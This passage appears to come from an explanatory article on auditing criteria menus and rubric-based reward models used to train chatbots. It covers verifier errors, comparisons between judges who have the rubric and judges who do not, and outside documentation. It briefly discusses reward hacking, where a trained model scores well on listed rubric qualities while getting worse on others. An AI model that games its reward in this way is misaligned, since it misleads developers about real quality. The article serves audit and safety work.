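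Merging criteria can introduce a different error: the verifier may give credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer meets only some of them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 36% of the credits that a panel of stronger models unanimously rejected were of this kind. The auditor should therefore have the verifier judge each item separately and merge the results afterwards. Otherwise a winner might change because of a verifier mistake rather than the change in weights.

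### Judging with and without the rubric

In the last step, two groups of judges, one with the rubric and one without, compare the model's answers from before and after training. If only the judges with the rubric prefer the trained model, as happened in the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, training may have improved the listed qualities at the expense of others.

This test requires new judgments, and the auditor can run it only once training has begun. Testing several versions of the model during training takes more work but can catch a decline early. The judges without the rubric shouldn't receive any other list of qualities, though they will still apply their own criteria. If they also overlook autonomy, they could agree with the judges who use the rubric while the model becomes steadily pushier.

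A difference between the groups might also come from a verifier that applies good criteria badly. *DoGBench* checks for this separately, and its scoring model agreed with human reviewers on 310 of 330 criteria. One of the paper's authors settled disagreements among the reviewers, so the check was not fully independent. If the verifier is accurate and the two groups of judges still disagree, the list is the more likely cause.

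### Deciding what to add

An unlisted preference that an auditor finds doesn't necessarily belong on the menu. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), Movva and colleagues found that a refusal lowered an answer's win rate by 31%, often because people preferred a toxic alternative. A developer is unlikely to want to add "complies with toxic requests" to the menu. The researchers instead reversed the recorded choice in up to 1,000 of these comparisons before training a reward model. This raised the model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no loss in other areas.

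Raters' reasons for a preference can also differ from the apparent ones. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34%, although 75% of the raters described their politics as centre or left. The examples suggest that raters disliked the subject because it was irrelevant to their questions. A criterion about relevance would address that complaint, whereas a criterion against mentioning sustainability would also penalise answers to users who asked about it.

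Some gaps matter only for one way of solving the task, and *Rubricon* instructs the model that writes new criteria to reject them. For the job question, a reviewer might complain that an answer lacks a list of pros and cons, when a few good questions would help the user just as much. The criterion "Leaves the decision to the user" would allow both approaches.

Even when many raters mention autonomy, the designer still has to decide how to treat the users who ask about their job and want a verdict. Pan and colleagues let stakeholders, the people with an interest in the result, choose the criteria and permitted trade-offs. An audit can give stakeholders better information, but someone still has to choose who they are.

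### What outsiders can check

People outside a company often lack the form, the weights and the individual ratings, so they can't carry out most of these steps. They can do more when a developer publishes part of the material. Revel and colleagues needed only a public dataset and two open reward models, and Movva and colleagues used only public datasets. Published rubrics let anyone test different weights. Someone with access only to the finished chatbot could count how often it tells people to resign, but couldn't tell whether a menu or another part of training was the cause.

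Better documentation would make a criteria menu easier to audit. Clifford and colleagues want anyone who publishes a list of principles for auditing to name the models that found and applied the principles, and the method used to turn them into a verdict. Revel and colleagues suggest publishing preference datasets with labels for both intended and unintended features, so that others can check whether the two kinds are mixed up.

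Reiter and colleagues describe a 2026 report by a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research that sets out four criteria for measurement with AI in general. *Validity* is whether a tool measures the intended concept, and *performance* is whether it matches a benchmark. *Reliability* is whether it gives the same result under identical conditions, and *sensitivity* is whether the result holds under other reasonable designs. The task force recommends testing sensitivity by changing the wording, the decision rule or the model. A developer who followed this advice for the job form would publish the form and the number of verdicts that changed under each alternative.
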